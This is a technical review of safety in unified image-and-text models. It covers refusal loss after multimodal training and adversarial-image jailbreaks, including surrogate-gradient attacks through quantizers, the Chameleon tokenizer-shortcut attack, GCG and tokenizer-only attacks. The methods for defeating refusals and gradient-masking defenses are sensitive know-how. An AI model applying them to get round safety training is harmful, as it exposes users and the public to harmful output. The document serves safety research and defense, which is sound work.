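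| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Reads continuous vectors | 1.0% | 0.987 |
| Show-o2 | Reads continuous vectors, draws by diffusion | 9.7% | 0.894 |
| Tar-7B | Reads and draws with discrete tokens | 25.7% | 0.660 |
| Bagel | Reads continuous vectors, draws by diffusion | 46.3% | 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Text only | 3.2% | 0.965 |
| Tar-1.5B | Reads and draws with discrete tokens | 11.6% | 0.876 |
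| Harmon | Reads continuous vectors, also draws | 18.9% | 0.797 |

Each of the five unified models did worse than the text model it came from, but the drop ranged from 9 points for Show-o2 and Tar-1.5B to 47 for Bagel. The choice of judge doesn't explain the range. When a much larger model judged the replies again, Bagel's unsafe rate rose from 46.3% to 49.0% and Tar-7B's fell from 25.7% to 21.0%, so Bagel's was still higher.

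Both-Safe rates don't measure refusal directly, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct explicitly refused only 27.3% of the requests, and most of its other replies were harmless without being refusals. Show-o2 explicitly refused 51.9% but still gave five times as many unsafe replies as Qwen. For Tar-7B, the totals across all tasks imply an explicit refusal rate of at most 31% on text, which could still be higher than Qwen's. So the evidence that these models comply with more harmful requests is stronger than the evidence that they refuse fewer requests.

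Safety and general knowledge didn't decline together either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.741 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.667 for Bagel and 0.499 for Show-o2. Bagel lost the most safety but relatively little knowledge, while Show-o2 lost less safety and more knowledge. Forgetting everything at the same rate would not produce this pattern.

### The first token of the reply

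Peng and colleagues looked for the change inside the models by measuring which token each model was likely to produce first in response to 630 unsafe text prompts. The first token matters because replies that open with "Sorry" usually continue as refusals, unlike those that open with "Step".

Let p(x) be the probability that the reply starts with token x. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads that probability:

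H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

It is 0 when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. Peng and colleagues describe refusal margin only in words, as a measure of whether safety-oriented tokens remain more competitive than the alternatives, and they don't define refusal mass. If R is the set of tokens that typically open a refusal, the natural reading is:

refusal mass = Σ p(x) over all x in R

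refusal margin = (highest log p(x) in R) − (highest log p(x) outside R)

The mass is the total probability that the response opens with a refusal token. The margin is positive when the most likely refusal token is more probable than every other token, and negative when some other token is more probable. Peng and colleagues don't list the tokens in R, so others can't recompute the values exactly.

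| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.971 | 0.857 | 0.287 |
| Refusal mass | 0.942 | 0.173 | 0.00002 |
| Refusal margin | +7.544 | −6.409 | −11.918 |

Qwen almost always strongly favors one token to start its response, and that token is nearly always a refusal token. Bagel favors no single token and gives refusal tokens almost no probability. Its entropy equals that of a choice among about 18 equally likely tokens, assuming natural logarithms.

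Tar probably opens with a refusal token on a minority of prompts and gives such tokens almost no probability on the rest. If refusal tokens had a 17% chance on every prompt, the margin would be around −1.6, not −6.4.

The measurement fits the behavioral results in direction but not in size. Bagel almost never opens with a refusal token, yet about half of its text replies in the benchmark were safe. Qwen has a refusal mass of 0.942 but an explicit refusal rate of 27.3%, so R probably includes openings that often lead to replies the judge didn't count as refusals. Further training can also change how a model usually opens its replies without changing what it will help with.

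Peng and colleagues suggest that unification creates a tension between precise safety responses and diverse output. The flatter distributions are consistent with that, but a general loss of chat tuning would also produce them. Measuring harmless prompts the same way would help separate the two explanations, as would including Show-o2, which lost much less safety.

Tar occasionally produced image tokens on text-only tasks, and Peng and colleagues suggest that decoding text and images together may cause interference. Han and colleagues gave Tar a single vocabulary for words and image tokens, so any probability assigned to an image token is unavailable to a word that would start a refusal, such as "Sorry".

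Competition from image tokens can't account for most of the drop. If removing those tokens were enough to raise Tar's refusal mass from 0.173 to Qwen's 0.942, they would have to hold at least 0.942 − 0.173 = 0.769 of the first-token probability on average. Tar would then start most text replies with an image token, rather than only occasionally. The shared vocabulary could still weaken refusal indirectly, if learning to predict image tokens changed the weights that also process text.

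### Further training and missing safety data

Learning to read images can weaken a model's refusal of harmful text requests, even if the model uses no discrete image tokens and doesn't learn to generate images. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned the safety-trained text model LLaMA-2-Chat 7B into a model that reads images through an adapter. They first removed any training example whose text or image an automatic filter flagged as unsafe, but the average attack success rate on two sets of harmful text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%.

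The model's helpfulness on ordinary text tasks barely changed, but it became less cautious in general. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a Python process), its refusal rate fell from 68% to 19.6%. Some of the refusals it lost were excessive, but the rise in harmful answers shows that it also lost useful ones.

These results show that refusal can weaken without image tokens interfering with words, since an adapter-based model has no image tokens. The filtered training data also make it unlikely that the model simply learned from harmful examples. Lee, Kim and colleagues found large changes in layers that earlier research had linked to safety, which fits the idea that new training overwrites old behavior. However, they didn't train a matching model on harmless text alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss was specific to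 images. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning often weakened the safety of text models too.

If further training removes refusal, adding safety examples should help. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this with VLGuard, a set of safety examples that include images. Mixing VLGuard into the image training cut the success rate of harmful requests with images to 3.1%, but left the rate for text requests at 44.8%. Training on VLGuard afterwards reduced both rates to 0.7%, but the resulting model also refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest questions and did worse on image tasks.

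Missing safety data also explains a difference that Peng and colleagues present as evidence that unification weakens safety. Janus-Pro, which reads images as continuous vectors and generates them as discrete tokens, has a Both-Safe rate of 0.635 on text, against 0.978 for DeepSeek-VL-Chat. But only DeepSeek-VL-Chat has had safety training. A fairer comparison is DeepSeek-VL-Base, which reads images, starts from the same base model and is not labelled as safety-trained. It scores 0.648, almost the same as Janus-Pro. Their explicit refusal rates are also close, at 40.3% and 39.8%. Learning to generate images seems to have reduced Janus-Pro's safety on text very little, and the 34-point gap to DeepSeek-VL-Chat mostly reflects safety training.

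### What Bagel and Qwen2.5-VL rule out

The choice of starting model matters for Janus-Pro, but it can't explain why Show-o2, Tar-7B and Bagel differ so much if all three started from the same model. It's unclear whether Bagel did, because *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) names only "Qwen2.5 LLM" as its starting point, without specifying the chat-tuned version. If Bagel started from the base version, it had less safety behavior to lose, and part of its 47-point drop doesn't reflect lost safety behavior.

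Bagel is strong evidence that a model can have poor safety on text without a shared vocabulary for images and text. It has no discrete image tokens, and it separates image generation from text more than Tar does. One set of weights processes text and input images, and a second set, which text-only requests never use, processes the images it generates. Learning to generate images could still have affected text, because the image positions attend to the words in the prompt, which lets the image-generation objective adjust the weights that process those words.

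Qwen2.5-VL reads images and keeps a high safety score on text, so learning to read images doesn't inevitably weaken refusal. It may still do so on its own, because Peng and colleagues label Qwen2.5-VL as safety-aligned, and safety training may have prevented or repaired a loss. The result also doesn't show that generating images causes the loss in the other models, since Lee, Kim and colleagues found a large loss in a model that only reads them.

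Differences in training may also explain why Show-o2 lost less safety than Bagel. After a short stage that left the language model unchanged, Deng and colleagues trained Bagel's weights on more than 5 trillion tokens, about 5% of them from text-only data. The recipe lists no safety data. Xie, Yang and Shou (2025), in *Show-o2*, tried to protect what the language model already knew. They first trained only the new image components, on about 66 million image–text pairs, and then tuned the full model on 25 million selected examples. Show-o2's smaller safety loss would fit if damage grows with the amount of training that changes the language weights, but the two models differ in too many other ways to establish this. Show-o2's MMLU score also suggests that its recipe didn't protect general knowledge very well.

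BLIP3-o is a useful reference point because its developers froze the language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and trained only the part that generates images. Lee and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 47.7% for BLIP3-o and 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL on UniSAFE's text requests. Both models generate text with the same weights, so the one-point difference is probably random variation.

On the same UniSAFE requests, Bagel and Show-o2 reached 54.5% and 54.1%, only about six points above Qwen2.5-VL. UniSAFE words its text requests to sound harmless, for instance by presenting a scam email as security training material. The Qwen family already handles such requests badly, so its models have less safety to lose. The large losses in Uni-SafeBench therefore apply to openly harmful requests and probably shouldn't be extended to disguised ones.

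### Show-o, Show-o2 and the link with capability

UniSAFE compares two generations of one model. The original Show-o draws by filling in discrete image tokens over several steps, while Show-o2 uses continuous vectors. Their attack success rates were as follows.

| Task | Show-o | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text request, text reply | 15.5% | 54.1% |
| Request written inside an image, text reply | 0.0% | 13.2% |
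| Image and text request, text reply | 5.3% | 39.9% |
| Text request, image reply | 60.6% | 65.8% |

Show-o2, the newer model, looks far less safe than Show-o when it writes text. Its rate of unsafe replies was higher with all three judge models, but the rates varied widely between judges. For Show-o's replies to text requests, they were 3.6%, 11.3% and 31.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that part of the change comes from the starting model, because Show-o began from the small language model Phi-1.5 and Show-o2 from Qwen2.5.

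Show-o's scores suggest that its replies were harmless mostly because the model was weak, not because it was careful. UniSAFE rates each reply 0 for a refusal, 1 for harmless output, and 2 or 3 for harmful output. On requests written inside an image, Show-o had no harmful replies and an average rating of 1.00, which is possible only if it never refused. Most likely it couldn't read the requests or carry them out. Show-o2's higher rates of harmful output are what one would expect from replacing a weak model with one that can follow instructions, without adding much safety training, so they don't show that a careful model lost its refusals. The comparison is even weaker evidence about image tokens, because the starting model, its size and the image representation all changed together.

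Lee and colleagues argue more broadly that more capable unified models are riskier. Across four models (Show-o, Janus-Pro, Bagel and UniWorld-V1), they report a correlation of 0.963 between attack success on text output and scores on MMMU, the test of university-level questions with images. For image output, they report a correlation of 0.528 between attack success and a score for accurate drawing.

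The published numbers don't reproduce the first value. The four MMMU scores (0.274, 0.363, 0.553 and 0.586) and the success rates (6.9%, 36.4%, 47.5% and 46.8%) have a correlation of about 0.90. For image output, the printed values give a correlation of −0.28. Using only the success rates for drawing from text gives 0.53, which is probably how the reported figure arose. The printed image rates aren't comparable across models because they average over different tasks for each model.

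Four models are also too few to establish a correlation. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one at least as strong as 0.90, positive or negative, occurs by chance 10% of the time. The four models also exclude GPT-5, which combines strong capabilities with an attack success rate of 6.2% on text requests. Even a real correlation would partly reflect better understanding rather than weaker refusal, since a model must understand a harmful request before it can fulfill it. The data don't show whether gaining image abilities removes refusals.

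### Isolating the shared vocabulary

To measure the effect of the shared vocabulary, researchers would have to vary it while holding everything else constant. Li and colleagues have built much of the setup for this, because they compared image tokenizers using the same training recipe. The choice of tokenizer affected how well the model predicted ordinary text, so learning to predict image tokens can influence text processing. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether it influences refusal.

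A safety version of this experiment would start from one chat model that reliably refuses harmful text. Each copy would receive the same captions and text, the same number of training steps and no safety data:

| Version | What it learns | What the comparison with the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Captions and conversations without images | Starting point for the comparisons |
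| Continuous reader | To read images as continuous vectors | Effect of adding images |
| Discrete reader | To read images as tokens | Effect of quantized input |
| Separate output | To read and draw, choosing image tokens from their own list | Effect of learning to draw |
| Shared output | To read and draw, choosing words and image tokens from one list | Effect of the shared vocabulary |

The last comparison, between the shared-output and separate-output versions, is the most important. In the separate-output version, a marker for the start of an image would switch the model from choosing among words to choosing among image tokens, so words and image tokens could never compete for probability. If the shared-output version complied with clearly more of the harmful text requests, the shared vocabulary would be the likely cause. If refusal weakened equally in both versions, the cause would be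 the further training they share.

Researchers would need to train each version several times, because Tar-1.5B and Tar-7B show how much the loss of refusal can vary within one recipe. The tests should include openly harmful requests, disguised ones and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Researchers could then add the same safety examples at the end of each version's training to see whether any lost refusal is easy to restore.

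Researchers could test this on Tar today, without retraining, by blocking all image tokens during text replies. This would stop image tokens from competing directly with words. Judging by the first-token numbers, it would probably restore few refusals. If so, the remaining loss must come from changes in the weights.

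## Whether quantization protects a model from adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered to change a model's output. In an adapter-based model, the attacker can follow gradients from the reply back to the pixels. Shared-token models have a quantizer in that path, which blocks ordinary gradients. Some researchers argue that the quantizer protects these models, but attackers have known how to work around such blocks since 2018. A workaround succeeded on Chameleon in 2024, though less completely than the headline figures suggest.

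### The argument for protection

An attacker first defines a loss L, a number that is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The gradient ∂L/∂image describes how L would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The attacker then repeats one step many times:

image ← image − α · sign(∂L/∂image)

Every pixel value moves up or down by a small amount α, in whichever direction should lower the loss. A single backward pass through the model gives the direction for all 786,432 values in a 512 × 512 color image.

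With a quantizer in the path, the chain rule splits the gradient into three factors:

∂L/∂image = ∂L/∂c · ∂c/∂z · ∂z/∂image

Here z is the encoder's vector and c is the code that replaces it. Suppose again that the codebook holds (0, 0) and (1, 0) and that the encoder produces (0.48, 0.10). Raising the first value to 0.49 leaves the code at (0, 0), so ∂c/∂z is zero, and so is the whole product. The code changes only at 0.50, where it jumps and the derivative is undefined. An attacker at 0.48 therefore can't tell from the gradient that a different token is only 0.02 away.

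Without pixel gradients, an attacker has to search over tokens. Chameleon's codebook has 8,192 entries according to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), so an image of 1,024 tokens can take 2¹³³¹² forms, far too many to search exhaustively. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack on text, narrows this kind of search by using token gradients to shortlist promising replacements, which it then tests by running the model. GCG jailbreaks safety-trained models even though text tokens are also discrete. So even a perfect block on pixel gradients would make attacks take more computation without ruling them out.

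Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a defense on this argument in *Q-MLLM*. They added quantizers to an adapter-based model, so that each of the 576 vectors describing parts of an image became one of 16,000 codes. They tested it with a gradient attack that pushes the model toward agreeing with harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter Q-MLLM responded safely every time, even when the attacker could change the pixels without limit. LLaVA-1.5, which keeps its image vectors continuous, responded safely only 26.2% of the time under the same conditions. Q-MLLM also handled nearly all harmful text requests safely without an image, so it had refusal behavior to protect. A second attack succeeded on one request out of 40, and the model answered that request even without an image.

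Zhao and colleagues argue that the quantizer blocks the gradient completely, and as evidence they plot the attacker's loss over 2,000 steps. The loss declined steadily on LLaVA-1.5, while on Q-MLLM it fell for about 250 steps and then stopped falling. That initial fall doesn't fit their explanation, because with a zero gradient the image would never change and the loss would stay flat from the start. Some gradient must have reached the pixels, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how. Q-MLLM's training approximates gradients through the quantizer, so the approximation may have remained active during the attack. They also report no attack designed to get past the quantizer.

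### Surrogate gradients

Developers of image tokenizers face the attacker's problem themselves, because they have to train the encoder through the quantizer. *Selftok* (2025), which describes one such tokenizer, uses a standard solution called the straight-through estimator:

output = z + sg(c − z)

As before, sg marks a quantity that the training procedure treats as a constant. In the forward pass, the two z terms cancel and the output is the code c. In the backward pass, only the first z counts, so the gradient passes through as if the quantizer weren't there. In the toy example, if a larger first value in the code would lower the loss, an attacker following this gradient raises the 0.48. A few steps take it past 0.50, and the token flips. The true slope at 0.48 is zero, so this gradient is wrong, but it points toward a useful change. A substitute like this is called a surrogate gradient.

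*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) turned the idea into a general attack. The attack runs the model normally in the forward pass and replaces the step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation only in the backward pass. Seven of the nine image-classifier defenses that a leading conference had accepted that year depended on making gradients unusable. The paper's attacks defeated six of them completely and the seventh partially.

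One of the six defenses, thermometer encoding, is closely related to quantization. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers' own attack reduced a classifier's accuracy to 50%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 1% with half the permitted change to the image, and to 0% with the full change. Attacks using surrogate gradients also defeated JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of color levels, which both round an image more coarsely.

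They also list warning signs that a defense only hides its gradients. One is that an attack fails even with unlimited changes to the image. Such an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so failing to fool a classifier must mean that the attack is weak. Q-MLLM's 100% score against unlimited changes matches this sign. The inference is less secure for jailbreaks, since nobody knows in advance that some image will make a given model comply. A defense that shows none of the signs may still hide its gradients, because the list doesn't cover every case, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Q-MLLM's score is therefore good evidence that it resists one attack, but weak evidence that it would resist attackers who take the quantizer into account.

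The straight-through estimator ignores where the codes lie. A more careful surrogate replaces the choice of the nearest code with a weighted average of all of them, where code cⱼ has the weight

wⱼ = exp(−‖z − cⱼ‖²/τ) / Σₖ exp(−‖z − cₖ‖²/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favor the nearest code. With τ = 0.1, the vector (0.48, 0.10) gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40 and an output of (0.40, 0). Moving to (0.52, 0.10) swaps the weights and gives (0.60, 0), a gradual change, whereas the real quantizer jumps from one code to the other. A much lower temperature matches the real quantizer more closely but makes the gradient nearly zero away from the boundary, so the attacker has to balance accuracy against a usable gradient.

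The choice of surrogate can change a study's conclusion. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed speech through audio tokenizers before a speech-recognition model transcribed it. Without this step, an attack raised the share of words the Whisper model got wrong from about 5% to 77%. With the step in place, an attack of the same strength that used an identity surrogate, which treats the gradient of the step as 1, made the model get only about 7% of words wrong, which would suggest excellent protection. When the attack used the weighted average instead, errors rose substantially for tokenizers with few or a moderate number of codebooks.

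However, their comparison also varied how much of the tokenizer was replaced. The identity surrogate replaced the entire audio tokenizer, including its encoder and decoder, whereas the weighted average replaced only the quantization and kept the true gradients of the other parts. This probably explains some of the difference. An attacker who uses the straight-through estimator for the quantizer alone, as tokenizer developers do, should get a better gradient than the audio result suggests.

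### The attack on Chameleon

In October 2024, Rando and colleagues published the first attack to pass gradients all the way from a shared-token model's reply back to the image's pixels. They attacked the safety-trained Chameleon-7B, assuming an attacker who has full access to the weights and wants a single image that makes the model comply with any harmful text request. The image could look like anything, including noise. Only the text contained harmful content, so the attack could be compared directly with attacks on text.

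The attacker adjusts the image so that the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing, since a reply that starts that way usually continues with the harmful content. In effect, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p(agreeing openingᵢ | image, requestᵢ)

summed over the requests used to make the image. The formula in the paper instead multiplies together, over all requests, the probability of a refusal minus the probability of agreement. This can't be literally what they minimized for several requests, because two successful attacks would each contribute a negative number and their product would be positive. The choice of opening mattered a great deal. A bare word of agreement gave success rates below 20%, while an opening that also restated the request gave about 70%. Penalizing refusals as well brought no benefit.

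To obtain gradients, Rando and colleagues trained two small networks, which they call tokenizer shortcuts. Each takes one of the encoder's 1,024 vectors and skips the quantizer:

- The embedding shortcut predicts the embedding that the transformer would have looked up for the real token. Its output can be any vector of 4,096 numbers.
- The one-hot shortcut predicts which token the quantizer would choose, as a set of probabilities. The transformer then receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.

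The one-hot shortcut resembles the weighted average in the audio attack, but its weights come from a trained network instead of a distance formula. Rando and colleagues give the shortcut 16,384 possible tokens, twice the codebook size in *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, and don't explain the difference.

The researchers made a separate adversarial image for each of 80 requests and measured the attack's success first with the shortcut still in the model and then with the real tokenizer back in place.

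| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Success with shortcut in the model | Success with real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Text (GCG) | Not applicable | 63.8% |
| No attack | Not applicable | 2.5% |

The last column matters most for anyone who runs a model, because a user who uploads an image can't replace the tokenizer. The other column applies to an attacker who has already modified the model's software. That attacker has better options, such as subtracting the refusal direction, which worked on more requests and needs no image.

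The two shortcuts differ so much in the last column because they let the attacker use different vectors. The embedding shortcut can produce vectors that lie between or beyond the real token embeddings. An attack moves toward such vectors if they lower the loss, but the real tokenizer then replaces them with ordinary codes, which removes the effect. The one-hot shortcut can only mix real embeddings, so its images stay closer to what real tokens can represent, and about two thirds of its successful attacks still worked after real tokenization.

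Quantization gave some protection, but only against attacks that ignored it. The 47.5% may also underestimate what was possible at the time. Rando and colleagues used the shortcut in both the forward and backward directions while optimizing the images. Athalye and colleagues had found that approximating in both directions was either useless or many times less effective than approximating only in the backward direction. Using the real tokenizer in the forward direction would have made every step use actual tokens, but Rando and colleagues report no such test.

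The result also depended heavily on the temperature of the one-hot shortcut. The shortcut normally gives almost all the probability to the token the quantizer would choose for each vector. That leaves hardly any gradient for the alternatives, so Rando and colleagues had to raise the temperature. Without this change, success was 12.9% with the shortcut and 0% with the real tokenizer. At the best temperature the rates were 71.3% and 47.5%, and at the next higher one they dropped to 46.8% and 7.8%. The paper doesn't mention using separate requests to choose the temperature, so the best rates may be somewhat optimistic, although an attacker can also try several temperatures and keep whichever works. Several of the other rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 80, so those runs must have covered a different number of requests.

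### Compared with attacks on text

Rando and colleagues conclude that images outperform text as a way to jailbreak Chameleon. With the shortcut in place, the better image attack succeeded on 57 of 80 requests and GCG on 51. The difference is 7.5 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, its standard error is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/80 + p₂(1 − p₂)/80] = √[(0.7125 × 0.2875 + 0.6375 × 0.3625)/80] ≈ 0.074

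or 7.4 points. A gap of about one standard error could easily be chance. Both attacks used the same requests, so comparing them request by request might give a more precise answer, but the paper doesn't include those results.

The order reverses with the real tokenizer, because GCG needs no shortcut and keeps its 51 successes, while the image attack drops to 38. The gap is 16 percentage points, or about two standard errors. The evidence therefore suggests that text attacks are more effective against an unmodified Chameleon-7B, although a better surrogate might change that.

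They also estimate that a successful image attack takes about a third of the computation of a successful text attack. Both took around 100 steps. The table below shows the computation recalculated in token operations (one pass of one token through the model), using their assumption that a backward operation takes three times as much computation as a forward one.

| | Image attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|
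| Tokens the attacker controls | 1,024 | 20 |
| Forward passes per step | 1 | 512 |
| Backward passes per step | 1 | 1 |
| Forward operations in 100 steps | 102,400 | 1,024,000 |
| Backward operations in 100 steps | 102,400 | 2,000 |
| Total, in forward operations | 409,600 | 1,030,000 |

The paper gives about 20,000 backward operations for GCG, which looks ten times too high, since 20 tokens × 1 pass × 100 steps is 2,000. The mistake hardly matters because forward passes make up most of GCG's compute. Correcting it lowers the ratio from 2.65, which the paper rounded to 3, to 2.5.

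A larger omission has the opposite effect. The count covers only the tokens that the attacker controls, but each pass also processes the request and the target reply. If those add 50 tokens, one step takes 4 × 1,074 = 4,296 operations for the image and 515 × 70 = 36,050 for GCG, a ratio of about 8. Storing intermediate results for the unchanging part of the text would reduce GCG's computation somewhat. Images therefore probably take less computation to optimize than the paper estimates, at least while the shortcut stays in the model. This undermines the last step of the argument for protection, that a quantizer leaves attackers with only slow discrete search.

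### Other requests and other models

An attacker would prefer one image that works for every request. Rando and colleagues optimized single images on 1, 10 or 20 requests and tested them on 80 other requests. With the embedding shortcut, success on these unseen requests was 31.3% after training on one request and 72.5% after training on 10 or 20. Success peaked at 53.8% with the one-hot shortcut and at 50.0% with GCG.

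The paper's headline figure, 72.5%, was almost certainly measured with the embedding shortcut in place. The paper does not specify this, but none of the images made with the shortcut for individual requests worked with the real tokenizer. The result therefore shows that a single image can generalize across requests in a modified Chameleon. How well such an image would work against the ordinary model is unknown.

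None of the images transferred to other models. On the larger Chameleon-30B, the success rate was 0% and the refusal rate stayed at 98.8%, the same as without an attack. With no successes in 80 attempts, the true success rate is probably below about 4%. On LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model with some refusal behavior, the success rate rose from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of one request. Text from GCG raised it to as much as 41.3%.

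The embedding-shortcut images unsurprisingly failed, since they don't work even on Chameleon-7B with its real tokenizer, and LLaVA has no place to insert Chameleon's shortcut. The one-hot images are the proper test because they survive real tokenization. They also failed, but Chameleon-30B refuses almost everything, which makes it a difficult target for any attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer between adapter-based models, so poor transfer may be due more to the methods of 2024 than to a lasting property of adversarial images.

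### Circuit Breakers

Rando and colleagues also tested another defense against these images, Circuit Breakers, which a different team had introduced earlier in 2024. It retrains a model so that harmful content produces internal activations unlike those that previously led to harmful answers, while leaving activations for harmless content unchanged. An attack may still stop the model from refusing, but the model can no longer give a useful harmful reply. For Chameleon, this retraining used only text.

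They made new images and new GCG texts to attack the retrained model. The last column of the table is the share of replies that were neither harmful nor refusals.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Refused after | Neither, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% | 81.3% | 17.4% |
| Image per request, one-hot | 71.3% | 0.0% | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Image per request, embedding | 70.0% | 3.8% | 64.6% | 31.6% |
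| One image from 10 requests, embedding | 72.5% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 48.7% |
| One image from 20 requests, embedding | 72.5% | 10.0% | 53.8% | 36.2% |
| GCG text per request | 63.8% | 10.0% | 37.5% | 52.5% |

Success rates fell to between 0% and 10% across all the image attacks. For the two attacks with one image per request, about a third of the replies were neither harmful nor refusals. Many of these were probably gibberish, because Circuit Breakers often made the model produce strings of special characters. The automatic judges sometimes counted such strings as successful jailbreaks, so Rando and colleagues excluded any reply with more than 15 special characters. This rule is sensible, but it accounts for part of the drop, and they don't report how much.

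Another weakness of the judges is that they can label the same reply both unsafe and a refusal. They must have done so in one GCG test on the original model, where they labeled 50% of replies unsafe and 60% refusals. The shares in the last column are therefore minimums.

Training on text protected against adversarial images in these tests, where the harmful request was always in the text and the image served only to suppress the refusal. Circuit Breakers act on the harmful content and the reply, which were the same kinds of text the model had seen in training. The result is therefore good evidence that the defense doesn't depend on how an attacker suppresses refusal. It doesn't show whether the defense would respond to harm that appears only in a picture.

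The attacks on the retrained model also kept the same goal of making it begin its reply by agreeing. An attacker who knows about Circuit Breakers could target the model's internal activations instead, which Rando and colleagues did not test. They also don't report how the retraining affected responses to harmless requests, which matters because the model already refuses too many of them. Filtering out improbable inputs would not be a substitute for retraining, since Chameleon assigns these images no lower a probability than ordinary ones.

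### Newer models

Rando and colleagues expected that their results might change with newer models, but no one appears to have published a similar jailbreak test on Emu3, Tar or LongCat-Next.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. One of their targets was UniTok-MLLM, which combines the language model LLaMA-2-7B with a tokenizer that has eight codebooks of 4,096 entries. They used the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the quantizer. When they let each color value change by at most 2 steps out of 255, average accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell from 66.9% to 10.0%. With a limit of 4 steps, it fell to 6.4%.

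If quantization were a serious obstacle, one would expect smaller effects, and only from much larger changes. The attack also doesn't depend on leaving a shortcut in the model, because the straight-through estimator keeps the real quantizer in the forward pass. But making a model answer wrongly is easier than making it comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, since almost any disturbance can produce a wrong answer.

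A second experiment came closer to a jailbreak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues chose a sentence in advance and adjusted an image until UniTok-MLLM produced that sentence as its caption. In their published examples, a photograph of zebras led to an insult and a street scene to a request for a money transfer. The attacker therefore had precise control over the output, at least in these cases. The paper describes no safety training for UniTok-MLLM and doesn't test refusals, so the harmful captions aren't jailbreaks. They also published only a few examples and no success rate. (The same paper describes attacks that need only the tokenizer and not the language model.)

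For LongCat-Next, which uses eight codes per image position, the effect of quantization is harder to predict. Each additional code brings the quantized vector closer to the original, so the straight-through estimator, which treats the two as equal, becomes more accurate. This should help an attacker, but the audio study by Prescott and colleagues gives little support for it. Under their strongest attack, errors often stayed level or fell as they added codebooks. More codebooks also preserve speech better, which lowers errors even without an attack, so their results don't separate the effect of easier attacks from that of clearer input.

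## The image tokenizer as a point of attack and of defence

An attacker can mislead a shared-token model by attacking only its image tokenizer. The tokenizer runs first, so any wrong tokens it produces from a picture affect everything after it. In the toy example, moving the encoder's vector from (0.48, 0.10) to (0.52, 0.10) replaces token 1 with token 2. The language model receives only the token, which doesn't record how close the vector was to the boundary.

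The tokenizer is also the easiest part to obtain and attack. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the language model in such a system has roughly ten to a hundred times as many parameters as the tokenizer. Developers often publish their tokenizers, and others reuse them unchanged. For example, the TiTok tokenizer supplies the image tokens for FuseLIP, a family of models that match images with text. If two models use the same frozen tokenizer, a picture produces the same tokens in both. An attacker could therefore prepare an image on the public tokenizer and use it against a model whose other weights are secret.

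A similar attack already works against commercial models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes altered images made with several public versions of CLIP, a vision encoder that many adapter-based models use. The images also fooled closed production models, which failed to recognize the original and the altered picture as the same even when shown them side by side. CLIP produces continuous vectors, so this isn't direct evidence about image tokens, but it shows that an attacker can use public components to make images that fool closed models.

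### Attacking the tokenizer alone

In February 2026, Bhagwatkar and colleagues published the first systematic study of adversarial attacks on discrete image tokenizers. Their tokenizer-only attack looks for a small change δ to the image x that maximizes

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²

where hᵢ is the encoder's vector for token i before quantization, and no color value may change by more than a limit ε. In other words, the attack pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their normal values, and vectors that move far enough end up nearest to different codes. The attacker doesn't need the correct answer, the user's question, the codebook or the language model.

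This attack doesn't need a surrogate gradient either, because it measures distance before the quantizer, where the encoder is still smooth and ordinary gradients can be computed back to the pixels. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried measuring the distance after quantization, which worked less well. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the smaller version of FuseLIP classified 50.2% of images correctly under this variant, compared with 37.8% under the standard attack.

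They compared this attack with whole-model attacks, which follow gradients back from the final answer and use the straight-through estimator to carry them through the quantizer. The table shows accuracy when each color value could change by at most 4 steps out of 255. UniTok can classify images without a language model because its training matched images with captions. UniTok-MLLM adds a language model and answers questions.

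| Model and test | No attack | Tokenizer-only attack | Whole-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, Caltech101 | 85.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, Imagenette | 99.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| UniTok-MLLM, VQAv2 | 73.2% | 38.1% | 8.5% |
| UniTok-MLLM, OK-VQA | 59.6% | 24.9% | 0.8% |
| UniTok-MLLM, GQA | 68.0% | 41.8% | 10.0% |

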